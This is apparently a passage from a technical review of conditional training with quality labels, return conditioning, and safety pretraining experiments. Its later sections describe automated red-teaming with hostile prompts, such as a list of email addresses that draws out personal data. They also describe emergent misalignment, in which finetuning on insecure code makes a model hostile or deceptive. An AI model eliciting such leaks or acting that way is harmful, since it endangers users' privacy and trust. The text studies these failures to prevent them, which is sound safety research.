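The last term teaches the model to write text that fits the label, which is the aim of conditional training. If the label comes after the text, the same loss splits the other way:

$$-\log p(c, x) = -\log p(x) - \log p(c \mid x).$$

When the label comes after the text, the model learns to write like the whole corpus and then grade what it has read. You can't ask such a model for good text directly, but you could have it write several answers and keep those it grades well. Fan and colleagues tried this position to speed up training, reasoning that predicting the grade gives the model extra practice. With the rounded quality score after the text, a model needed 80 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. With the finer score before the text, it needed 60 billion.

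When developers cut a long document into fixed-length sequences for training, a label at the start of the document may be missing from the later sequences. Keskar and colleagues used short sequences, of 256 or 512 tokens, and repeated the code naming the text's source at the start of each. Fan and colleagues likewise attached the label to every piece of a long document.

Labels can be new tokens or ordinary text. A new token has a single, fixed meaning, but a model that has finished its main training has never seen it. When Korbak and colleagues added labels at that stage, they started each new token's internal representation at the average of all the others, plus a little noise. Even so, the model got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of further training. A label written in ordinary text, such as a web address, avoids this problem.

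### Whether the loss covers the label

When the label comes first, the term $-\log p(c)$ only trains the model to predict labels. If a document has a single label at its start, the model can learn only how common each label is. In the three-writer corpus, where 26% of texts are good, even a perfect model would lose about 0.57 nats per label on average, because nothing in the context helps predict it. Developers can leave this term out, which is called masking the loss. The model then still reads the label but isn't trained to predict it.

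Korbak and colleagues included the label in the loss. Because they labelled each sentence, the model learned to predict from the text so far whether the next sentence would be good or bad, and could then write the labels itself. The MeCo researchers excluded the web address from the loss after preliminary experiments in which training the model to predict it slightly hurt test scores. An address is also several tokens long, so predicting it takes up more of the training signal than predicting a one-token label.

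For roughly the first 3.8 trillion of about 17.6 trillion tokens in the main training stage, StepFun computed the loss on both the metadata and the text. After that, it kept the metadata in front of the text but excluded it from the loss. StepFun hypothesizes that the model had by then learned to use the metadata, so it was better to devote all the training signal to the text.

StepFun used quality scores to select text and used labels for other things. Six lightweight scorers sorted its web pages into five tiers. The developers discarded the bottom two and sampled more heavily from the upper ones.

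### Teaching the model to work without labels

A model that has always seen labels may do badly when it gets none. In the MeCo experiments, a model trained only on text with web addresses averaged 50.3 when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. On a set of hard science questions, its score fell from 42.7 to 28.8.

One option is to leave some texts unlabelled at random. Those texts are then a fair sample of the corpus, so an ideal model given no label will imitate the corpus as a whole. But if most of the unlabelled texts are bad, perhaps because the scorer fails on garbled pages, a missing label becomes a sign of bad text.

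The share of labels that developers leave out varies widely. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which made the model slightly better at predicting text generated by GPT-3, their measure of general ability, with almost no increase in unwanted content. Fan and colleagues dropped 10% of labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which trained models on artificial strings generated by a formal grammar, hid the labels half the time. It replaced them with placeholder tokens instead of deleting them, so the string always started at the same position.

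MeCo instead trains with web addresses for the first 90% of the run and on plain text for the last 10%, the "cooldown" in its name. This gave an average score of 56.7, while mixing in 10% plain text throughout training gave 56.4. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.3 difference is weak evidence that one schedule is better. The gap between either score and the 50.3 is much more convincing. The labels still have an effect after the cooldown, since the finished model responds to a web address in its prompt.

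### What happens at generation time

At generation time, the good label should have the same form and position as in training, with the user's prompt after it. If the model learned to predict labels, one also has to decide how to handle any it generates. For ordinary prose, Korbak and colleagues put "good" at the start and set the probability of both labels to zero after that. For the code-style task, they blocked only "bad", so the model could write "good" before each new line, as in its training data. They deleted those labels afterwards.

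A user's prompt can contradict the label. When Korbak and colleagues tested their model with prompts designed to provoke abuse, they placed the "good" label before the prompt. The label was therefore followed by offensive text, a combination that the training labels were meant to rule out.

A label made of readable parts can work even if it never appeared in training. Keskar and colleagues gave their model invented web addresses for news stories about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. In the MeCo experiments, the researchers picked an address to suit each test, such as the invented www.factquizmaster.com for one set of questions, and the model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses barely helped a model trained without web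 addresses, whose average rose from 55.7 to 55.8.

The choice of label can matter more on a single task. On a set of common-sense questions with no worked examples, the MeCo model scored 60.9 when given the address of a real trivia site, 54.7 with no address, and 53.6 when given the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

How a model writes without a label depends on its training. The model in *CTRL* always had a code naming its source in front of its text, so it has no default way of writing without one. Fan and colleagues tested their models with two marker tokens and nothing between them, the same format the models saw in training when a label was dropped. Leaving out AlphaCode's tag lowered both measures, but not by a statistically significant amount. With the three writers, an ideal model trained with labels randomly removed from some of its text would write good text only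 26% of the time without a label.

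## Does a high score pick out skill or luck?

A quality label records how a text turned out, which can depend on more than the writing. If a developer labels stock tips by how much money they made, the top label covers reckless tips that got lucky as well as sound advice, and a model conditioned on that label imitates both. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in games and simulated control tasks, using return conditioning.

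### Return conditioning step by step

The best-known version comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of Atari games and simulated robots. Each record lists the situations, the actions and the reward after each action. The algorithm replaces each reward with the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end:

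$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

For example, if three moves earn 0, 2 and 1, the returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 1. The training sequence is $\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots$, and the network learns to predict each action $a_t$ from what comes before it.

To play a game, we give the network a starting situation and a target, such as the return an expert would get. The network chooses an action, and the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target before the next step. If the target was 3 and the first move earned 2, the network next chooses an action of the kind that usually preceded a further return of 1 in the training data.

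Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace the idea to two lines of work from 2019, Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning and Reward-Conditioned Policies. Both applied it to agents that could still gather new experience.

The Decision Transformer, which conditions on return, averaged about 75 on nine datasets of simulated walking and running, where an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-Learning, an offline method that estimates the value of each action, averaged about 64, and behavioural cloning stayed below 50. The Atari results were less even. The Decision Transformer beat cloning on Breakout, by 268 to 139, but on Qbert it scored 15, compared with 17 for cloning and 104 for Conservative Q-Learning.

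These tasks involve very little chance. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that an agent can often solve such tasks by replaying actions that worked before, and that this hid a weakness of the method.

### What chance does to a high request

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far return conditioning can fall short of the return one asks for, assuming unlimited data and a perfect learner. Their Theorem 1 covers tasks of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and requires the program to subtract rewards from the target as they arrive. If $G$ is the requested return, averaged over starting situations, and $J$ is the average return the policy actually gets, then

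$$G - J \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures chance in the environment. At any step, the probability that an action has something other than its usual result is at most $\epsilon$. Coverage, $\alpha$, is found by taking the share of records from each starting situation that reached the requested return, then choosing the lowest share.

Suppose a task has 10 steps and each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unusual result. If half the records reached the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.4 out of a possible total of 10. If only one record in 100 did, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible total. A little randomness can do more harm when few records reached the requested return, because a larger share of those records may have reached it by luck.

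One of their examples has a single step and two actions, which the recorded players chose equally often. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first action always gives a reward of 0.9, while the second gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Only the second action can produce a return of 1, so a policy conditioned on that return always takes it and averages 0.1. Plain behavioural cloning would average 0.5.

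The policy does get a return of 1 more often than the recorded players, in 10% of attempts instead of 5%. The mistake was to ask for the highest return when the aim was a high average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this as choosing actions for the upper tail of their returns instead of the mean.

Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem in this example, but in a second example no target score would. Both actions score either 1 or 0. The good one scores 1 in 90% of cases, but players chose it only 10% of the time. The bad one scores 1 in 10% of cases, and players chose it the other 90% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successes, so a policy asked for 1 picks each equally often. Even with unlimited data, it would succeed only half the time, which is better than the recorded players' 18% but well below the 90% it would get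 by always choosing the good action.

Paster and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile game in which new tiles appear at random. A player won by making a tile worth 128. A Decision Transformer conditioned on return won about 60% of the time, while an agent trained on labels that left out luck won about 80%. Training the return-conditioned agent on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not help.

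Chance does not always do this much harm. Rawat simulated a shop pricing perishable stock under random demand and trained policies on 500 recorded selling seasons. Two return-conditioned policies earned 97.0% and 96.3% of the best possible income, and plain cloning earned 96.8%. The recorded prices were already good, so requesting a high return could improve little on them, and it did not make the policies gamble either.

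### Which text labels involve chance

*From r to Q* (2024) and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) both describe the result of each token choice in a language model as deterministic, since adding a token always produces the old text plus that token. If a fixed program scores the finished text, the text fully determines the score. So $\epsilon = 0$, and the theorem's bound on the shortfall is zero as long as the requested score occurs in the data. The user's prompt can still be random, because the theorem allows a random starting state.

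This is an inference from a theorem about control problems, not a measurement on language models. It applies to a test suite that always gives the same verdict on the same input, or to a fixed classifier, even an inaccurate one.

The model's own sampling doesn't count as chance in the theorem, because the label guides the later tokens too. If an ideal model opens an essay as only a brilliant writer would, it also continues the essay as that writer would. Real models do this less reliably. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that approximation errors can act like chance even in a deterministic task, so that return conditioning favours ambitious actions that are hard to follow up. A language model could similarly learn to begin a difficult proof that it cannot finish.

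When forecasts are labelled by what happened later, the best score can reflect luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half the writers say 70%, and the other half say 100%. Forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The honest writers get 0.09 or 0.49, which averages 0.21, and the overconfident ones get 0 or 1, which averages 0.30. The Brier score rewards honesty on average, but only the overconfident writers can get a perfect score of 0, so a model asked for the best score would always claim certainty.

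Chance affects a dialogue because nobody can predict exactly how the other person will respond. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks where this matters. If a developer labels a sales pitch by whether the customer bought something, the label depends on the customer's mood and budget as well as the pitch.

With only two labels, however, luck is less harmful. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) treats the comment on a response as a random draw that depends on the prompt and the response. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each response by its chance of getting a good comment. Suppose half the answers please 60% of readers and the other half please 20%. An ordinary imitator pleases 40% of readers, and an ideal model conditioned on "pleased" pleases 50%. Noise keeps it below 60%, but it can't push it under 40%. If $q(x)$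 is the chance that text $x$ gets the good label, the conditioned model earns that label with probability

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q(x)]} \ge \mathbb{E}[q(x)],$$

because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. This holds for a single text that receives its label at the end. It doesn't hold in general for long exchanges, where other people's replies also change what the model has to say next.

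The evidence on text fits this account but hardly tests it. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained models to suggest replies for human agents in bookings and customer service. A suggestion scored 1 if it was close enough in meaning to what the human agent had said, and 0 otherwise, so a sound suggestion could score 0 because the agent happened to make a different point. The offline methods, including return conditioning, still improved this score by 1.5% to 5% over ordinary training, depending on the dataset. But the score didn't include the customer's reaction, so the experiment provides little evidence about labels based on reactions.

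*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used user feedback to improve a model's answers in training, rather than as labels to condition on. Most negative feedback followed an unsatisfactory answer, so the feedback was informative, but training on it improved results on one benchmark and not on a harder one. A direct test of luck would be to condition a model on forecasts labelled by outcome, for example, and check whether it became overconfident.

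### Votes that reward the wrong thing

Luck averages out over many readers, but some influences on a label don't. A label is confounded if something other than quality affects it and also leaves traces in the text. Collecting more votes then makes the label more precise without making it a better measure of quality.

Suppose half the answers on a forum concern a popular programming language and half an obscure one, and the answers are equally good. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second reach the 20 votes needed for a high-score label, then 91% of the answers with that label concern the popular language. A model given only this label as a prompt will write mostly about that language. Adding a specific question largely removes the problem, because the question sets the topic and the label then affects only how the model answers it.

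Timing is harder to remove, because answers to the same question arrive at different times. Suppose half the answers are hasty and appear within an hour, and half are careful and appear the next day, after most readers have left. If 30% of the hasty answers and 10% of the careful ones get enough votes for the high label, three quarters of the high-label answers are hasty. A model trained on these labels learns to write hasty answers when asked for high-vote ones. But if early and late answers read alike, timing would only add noise to the labels, because the text would contain no trace of it for the model to imitate.

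Similarly, if readers reward long answers for looking thorough, the model learns to write at length even where two sentences would do. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* notes that some people prefer detailed explanations and others short answers. A single label combines these readers' ratings, so a model asked for "good" writing produces whatever the larger or more active group likes.

A developer who knows that votes also depend on the question and on when an answer was posted can compare each answer only with others to the same question and of about the same age. The developer can also record an influence such as posting time as a second label, then ask the model for an answer that was posted late and still got many votes. Both options leave fewer examples in each group, and neither corrects for influences nobody has recorded.

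### Long texts and rare successes

Even when luck doesn't affect the score, coverage remains a problem because the corpus may contain very few texts that are good throughout. Suppose a text has 20 paragraphs and each is good half the time, independently of the others. The share of texts that are good throughout is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, so a corpus of 10 million such texts would contain about 10 of them.

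One person usually writes all the paragraphs in a text, so their quality is correlated. If half the writers produce good paragraphs 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, half of all paragraphs are still good, but now about 18% of 20-paragraph texts are good throughout. A corpus therefore needs consistent writers to cover long, consistently good texts, and the average quality of its paragraphs doesn't show whether it has any.

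Theorem 1 hides the difficulty because it assumes unlimited data. With $\epsilon = 0$, its limit is zero however small $\alpha$ is, as long as it isn't zero. For a model that has learned imperfectly, Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another limit. It says that the trained policy falls short of the ideal conditioned one by at most

$$\frac{C}{\alpha}H^2\sqrt{2L},$$

where $L$ is the remaining prediction error, averaged over the training data, and $C$ limits how much more often the ideal policy reaches any situation than the recorded players did. Dividing by $\alpha$ means that a small average error can hide a large error on the rare cases one asks for.

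They also construct a task without chance in which requesting a moderately high return is misleading. Players begin by choosing one of two routes equally often. The better route offers a reward of 1 per step, but players make the rewarded move only 10% of the time. The worse route offers 0.5 per step, and players make the rewarded move half the time. A total return of 5 is then about 98 times as likely to have come from the worse route. Only a return above $H/2$, which the worse route can't reach, shows that a player took the better one. Such returns occur in fewer than one in $10^{H/2}$ records, or fewer than one in 10 billion for a task of 20 steps.

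Something similar could happen with writing. If most attempts at an ambitious kind of essay fail and most attempts at a safe kind are adequate, a model conditioned on the label "fairly good" will favor the safe kind, even if the best essays are all ambitious. Sodhi and colleagues raise the coverage problem for dialogue as well, noting that the data needed grows exponentially with sequence length.

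### Labels that leave out luck

The obvious way to correct for luck is to label each action with its expected return, which averages over the lucky and unlucky outcomes. The table shows several labels applied to the first gambling example, where the average return was 0.5.

| What happened | Return | Return minus average | Expected return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sure action paid 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
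| The gamble paid 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| The gamble paid nothing | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Subtracting the average return from the actual return, as one might with the votes on an answer, corrects for easy questions but still ranks the lucky gamble highest. Expected return and advantage both rank the sure action above the gamble, because they give the gamble the same value whether or not it succeeded.

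The average is hard to estimate. Paster and colleagues estimate it with a method called ESPER. One network sorts the records into clusters by how the player behaved, and a second is trained to predict from the cluster what the environment will do next. The first network is penalised when its clusters improve that prediction, so the clusters come to describe the player's choices and leave out the luck. ESPER then averages the returns in each cluster and uses these averages as labels for an ordinary return-conditioned policy.

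This approach follows from a theorem in the same paper. With unlimited data, a policy can reliably reach a goal if and only if knowing that a record reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the player's actions. "Took the bet" meets this condition, but winning the bet doesn't, because a win reveals how the dice fell.

ESPER needs a model that predicts the environment reasonably well, and its two competing networks are sensitive to training settings. Different runs can cluster the same data differently. For text, the environment is the reader or the world, so labelling sales pitches this way would require a model of how customers respond.

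Wang and colleagues train a critic, a network that predicts an action's average return and how much that return varies. In one of their examples, one action has a 1% chance of returning 100 and another always returns 10. Their expected returns are 1 and 10, and the critic pushes the policy towards actions whose expected return matches the requested return. This adds a second network, whose errors can carry over to the policy.

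Averages are also harder to estimate for text than for games. A common opening move may appear in thousands of game records, but a particular paragraph usually appears once. The developer can ask several more people to rate the paragraph, which costs more but reduces the luck in the label. Nobody can rerun an election to see how often a forecast would have come true, so the developer has to estimate that average with a model that generalises from other forecasts.

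Advantage labels can also penalize a good opening because most writers continue it poorly. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) describes film reviews that begin "The movie wasn't...". Most are negative, but in its example the most positive reviews also begin this way. If the aim is a positive review, an advantage based on how writers usually continue would mark this opening as bad. Labeling the finished review avoids this problem, since a model asked for the best reviews can learn both the opening and how to continue it. Averaging is useful when scores vary for reasons outside the writer's control, but here they vary because of what the writer does next.

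Snell and colleagues deal with this by estimating the value of each token on the assumption that something close to the best continuation in the data will follow. At generation time, they multiply each token's probability by $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$, where $Q - V$ is the token's estimated advantage and $\beta$ sets how strongly it counts. Their model, trained on both toxic and non-toxic comments, produced fewer toxic comments than a model trained only on the non-toxic ones. People disagree about what is toxic, so this is some evidence that estimated values can cope with noisy labels on text. Training uses three transformers, one to imitate the text, one to estimate values, and a slowly changing copy of the second to keep the estimates stable.

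The usual way to improve coverage is to label smaller pieces of text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) observes that treating a whole response as one action gives no feedback on individual tokens. With only a final score, the return-to-go is the same at every token, so a Decision Transformer for text repeats one label. If each paragraph has its own label, as each sentence did in Korbak and colleagues' work, half the paragraphs in the 20-paragraph example are marked good, and the model has plenty to learn from.

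But the scorer may then miss a contradiction between the second paragraph and the nineteenth. The model also has to continue from long runs of good paragraphs, which were rare in its training data.

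## What did pretraining on preference labels achieve?

To compare labels with the alternatives, Korbak and colleagues trained the same 124-million-parameter network in six ways. It was the size of the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Each run used 3.32 billion tokens of text, about the best amount for a network of that size on a fixed computing budget.

The comparison was repeated for three aims, each with its own scorer: less toxic language, less personal information, and tidier Python, as judged by the rules of PEP 8, the language's style guide. The first two aims used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the third used 1.5 million files from GitHub.

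The personal-information detector flags names of people, places and organisations as well as phone numbers and email addresses, so a sentence that mentions Paris gets the same "bad" label as one that reveals a home address. A model can do well on this measure just by avoiding proper names.

### Six ways to train on the same text

| Method | What it does with text that scores badly |
|---|---|
| Plain training | Learns from it like any other text |
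| Filtering | Drops documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest until the token budget runs out |
| Conditional training | Learns from it, but after a "bad" token |
| Unlikelihood training | Learns to make its tokens less likely |
| Reward-weighted regression | Learns less from it, according to its score |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Learns less from it, according to how far its score falls short of a prediction |

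Unlikelihood training adds $\alpha \log(1-p)$ to the objective for each token in a bad segment, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. In advantage-weighted regression, an extra network output predicts each segment's score while the model is still reading it, and the weight depends on the difference between the actual score and this prediction.

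Korbak and colleagues tuned each method separately. They chose thresholds and weights using the same two measurements they later reported, one of unwanted content and one of general ability. Plain training has no thresholds or weights, so this tuning gives the other five methods a slight advantage.

### How much unwanted text remained

Each model generated 4,096 short texts without a prompt, apart from the "good" token for the conditional model, and a classifier scored them for toxicity. The average score was 0.0141 with plain training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, about 14 in 1,000 texts from the plain model were toxic, compared with 1 in 1,000 from the conditional model. The conditional model's average score was still falling when training ended.

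The same classifier supplied the labels and graded the results, so the test can't detect abuse that the classifier misses. Even by the classifier's standard, the model didn't perfectly imitate the sentences labeled "good", none of which scored above 0.00056. This may be because each generated text had a label only before its first sentence, whereas almost every sentence in training had its own.

Filtering scored best on code style, and conditional training came second. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for the other two aims. Both weighting methods improved only slightly on plain training.

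The weighting results may be weak evidence about weighting in general. Toxicity scores run from −1 for certainly toxic to 0 for certainly clean, and the paper lists $\beta = 1$ for reward-weighted regression. With the paper's formula, $\exp(R/\beta)$, the most toxic sentence possible still gets $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of a clean sentence's weight. For personal information, $\beta$ was 10 and the score was minus the number of detected items per character. A sentence with one item every 20 characters would have a weight of 0.995, practically the same as the weight of 1 it would have in plain training. These were the best settings the researchers tried, so steeper weights may have caused other problems.

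### The effect on general ability

The main measure of general ability was how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, or of OpenAI's Codex for code. The researchers sampled texts from the larger model and calculated the KL divergence from the probabilities that each small model assigned to those texts. This measure favours plain training, because GPT-3 was itself trained that way. A model can diverge from GPT-3 without getting worse at anything useful.

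Among the five methods that used scores, conditional training had the lowest toxicity and stayed closest to GPT-3. On the other two aims, personal information and code style, no method beat it on both measurements, and filtering lost the most general ability.

The researchers also finetuned the models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table gives the average test scores.

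| Method | Trained for low toxicity | Trained for little personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training stayed within a point of plain training both times, and the differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression learned very little in the toxicity experiment. This may be partly because both weighting methods processed 1,024 sequences per update in that experiment, compared with 64 for the other methods. The weighting methods therefore made only a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens.

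Conditional training did less well on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests. Every method that used scores did worse than plain training, except that filtering caught up when a model had 100 attempts per problem. Filtering and both weighting methods matched or beat conditional training. A style checker doesn't test whether code works, so there was no strong reason to expect the "good" label to help. The test format may also have hurt the conditional model. In training, a label preceded almost every line, but in the test the researchers put "good" only at the start and then blocked the model from writing either label.

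Conditional training also made the output somewhat less varied, as measured by the range of words across samples. The researchers saw no serious collapse in variety or large increase in repetition.

### Prompts designed to cause failures

Korbak and colleagues tested the models against hostile prompts written by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions. They asked it for prompts likely to provoke each kind of failure, measured how badly the small model responded, then showed InstructGPT some of the most successful prompts and asked for more. They repeated this for ten rounds.

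On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times better than the plain model's. But every method's scores kept getting worse from round to round, with no clear sign of levelling off, so an attacker with more time would presumably have found better prompts.

The results are less favourable for the single most successful prompts. For toxicity, the worst prompt produced an average score of 0.96 from the plain model, 0.16 from the conditional model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. For personal information, the worst prompt scored 0.036 with the plain model but 0.058 with the conditional one. That prompt was a list of email addresses, which the model evidently continued. Labels lowered the average risk but did not prevent this failure, because a list of addresses is strong evidence that another address comes next.

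### Was it a fair test of filtering?

The researchers have said they gave the "good" label to only about the safest 5% of sentences. This probably describes the toxicity experiment, because in the other two, they labeled any sentence or line with no detected problem "good". Filtering kept the best-scoring 25% of documents and trained on them about four times. Conditional training therefore targeted much more select text than filtering did, while the model still learned from the rest.

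Filtering also judged whole documents by their average score, while conditional training labeled each sentence. Suppose a document has 99 sentences with a toxicity score of 0.0005 and one with a score of 0.5. The average is about 0.0055, well above the filter's limit of 0.00078, so filtering discards all 100 sentences. Conditional training labels 99 of them good and one bad. Some of filtering's disadvantage may come from discarding clean sentences along with bad ones.

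A developer could also avoid the disadvantage of repetition. The Pile is much larger than the sample used here, so filtering more of it would provide fresh text to train on instead of the same documents four times. The experiment compares the methods on a fixed supply of text, a comparison that matters most when good text is scarce.

Unlikelihood training, one of the other methods, comes close to filtering by sentence when $\alpha$ is near zero. The model then learns from good segments and almost ignores bad ones, though the bad ones remain as context. On code style, where $\alpha$ was 0.01, the method reduced style errors only slightly. This is some evidence that skipping bad lines is not enough and that the labels themselves helped, although a line's style also depends on the lines before it.

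The 5% threshold also affects what the "bad" label means. If 95% of sentences carry it, then by Bayes' rule an ideal model conditioned on "bad" is at most $1/0.95$, or about 1.05, times as likely as an ordinarily trained model to write any given toxic sentence, so the two would hardly differ. In practice, the researchers saw toxic text when they asked for "bad", but they didn't study this mode systematically or compare its general ability with that of the "good" mode. A stricter definition of "bad" would make the label more dangerous if misused, because a larger share of the text with that label would be harmful.

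### Labels from the start or labels added late

Developers usually train a model on plain text first and deal with unwanted behaviour afterwards. Korbak and colleagues compared this with using labels throughout training. They trained models on plain text for half or 90% of the token budget, then added the labels for the rest.

The final score for personal information was 0.0013 detected items per character when labels were used from the start, 0.0018 when they were introduced halfway through, and 0.0023 when they were introduced for the last 10% of training. The paper's text says the last score came from finetuning on 3.3 billion tokens, but that is the entire training budget. The number is almost certainly a slip, repeated in Korbak's thesis, because the paper's set-up gives 300 million and one of its figures gives 330 million. The text also describes early labels as two to three times more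 effective than the shortest finetuning, but these scores differ by a factor of about 1.8.

Using labels from the start of pretraining also gave better protection against hostile prompts meant to elicit toxic text or personal information. For personal information, it took ten rounds of attacks to bring the model trained with labels from the start to the score that a finetuned model reached after one round.

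The researchers conclude that it is better to learn good behaviour from the outset than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. But the models that got labels late also saw fewer of them, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of having more labelled text. Adding new tokens also disrupted training for nearly a third of the shortest finetuning run. On the other hand, even that run was long compared with common practice, since developers often use less than 2% of the training budget for finetuning.

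The experiment doesn't show that labels beat reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to turn a language model into an assistant. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because the results they got with it weren't competitive. They expect labelled pretraining to reduce the amount of RLHF a model needs, not to replace it.

### Harmfulness tags in a larger model

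Korbak and colleagues didn't know whether their findings would hold for models with billions of parameters. They cited Google's PaLM 2 as a sign that control tokens can reduce toxicity even when only part of the pretraining text has them. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested a related method on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times the size of Korbak and colleagues' model.

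Researchers scored web text from 0 for safe to 5 for very harmful, using two classifiers and keeping the higher score. In unsafe passages, they inserted a warning tag at random positions, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, or about 50 tags in a 1,000-token passage. Safe text had no tag, so there was no equivalent of the "good" token to prompt the model with.

The tag helps choose between possible continuations. At each step, a search procedure called SafeBeam takes several candidate texts and checks the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next. It drops the half with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most likely of the remaining candidates. The model therefore scores its own candidates, much like a model that has learned to grade text from labels placed at the end.

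Besides using tags, Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe pages with explanations and context, turn the most harmful ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses to help, and write educational articles about why such requests are harmful. They then finetuned each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, they finetuned it on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training even though the material is harmless. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this last stage.

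| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus educational articles | 20.0% |
| The same plus harmfulness tags | About 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to learn how to respond to it. This result supports the case against simple filtering, but they got their best results by rewriting the harmful material instead of just labelling it.

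The drop from 20.0% to about 8% comes closest to measuring the effect of the tags alone, but the models differed in other ways. Those with tags in pretraining also had tagged examples in their instruction data and were presumably trained on unsafe text that the 20.0% model was not. The paper doesn't say whether the 8% figure also includes SafeBeam. It is also unclear how the tags affect general ability, because the table of general benchmark scores, which shows almost no change from the other measures, doesn't cover models trained with tags.

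Maini and colleagues then tested whether tags work as well when they are added only during instruction finetuning. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded, nearly four times as many as with tags in pretraining. They take this as proof that safety must start early. But the model tagged only in finetuning apparently had ordinary pretraining, without the rewritten pages, refusals and articles. It is fairer to compare how much the tags lowered the success rate in each case. Late tags cut it by roughly a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%, while early tags cut it by 60%, from 20.0% to about 8%. Starting early still looks better, but by a smaller margin than in the first comparison.

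### An instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour

A label can also be an ordinary instruction. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples that contain it, then leaves the request out when using the model. The developer hopes the model will associate the behaviour with the request and not do it by default. Two groups published papers on this method in October 2025, both about finetuning, not pretraining.

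In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on harmless habits. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, half in Spanish and half in French. When the training examples had no added instruction, the model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish examples were labeled with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in French when tested without it. All the Spanish examples had that label, so by Bayes' rule an ideal imitator that isn't given the label writes French.

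In another experiment, every finetuning example had the same instruction to speak Spanish and an answer in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction was removed, the finetuned model wrote in English, often in capitals. Bayes' rule doesn't predict this, because the finetuning data contain no examples without the instruction. The result depends on what the model had learned about the instruction before finetuning.

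Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole. This is plausible because next-token training pushes up a token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model would choose Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces the push from $0.99$ to $0.05$, a factor of about 20.

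The wording therefore has to mean something to the model. The researchers tested this on insecure code, which can cause what Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, where a model finetuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the wider hostility. So did an instruction saying that the model's code often has subtle errors. A similar instruction that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string. The tokens in Korbak and colleagues' experiment were different because they started without meaning and gained it in training by marking some sentences as good and others as bad.

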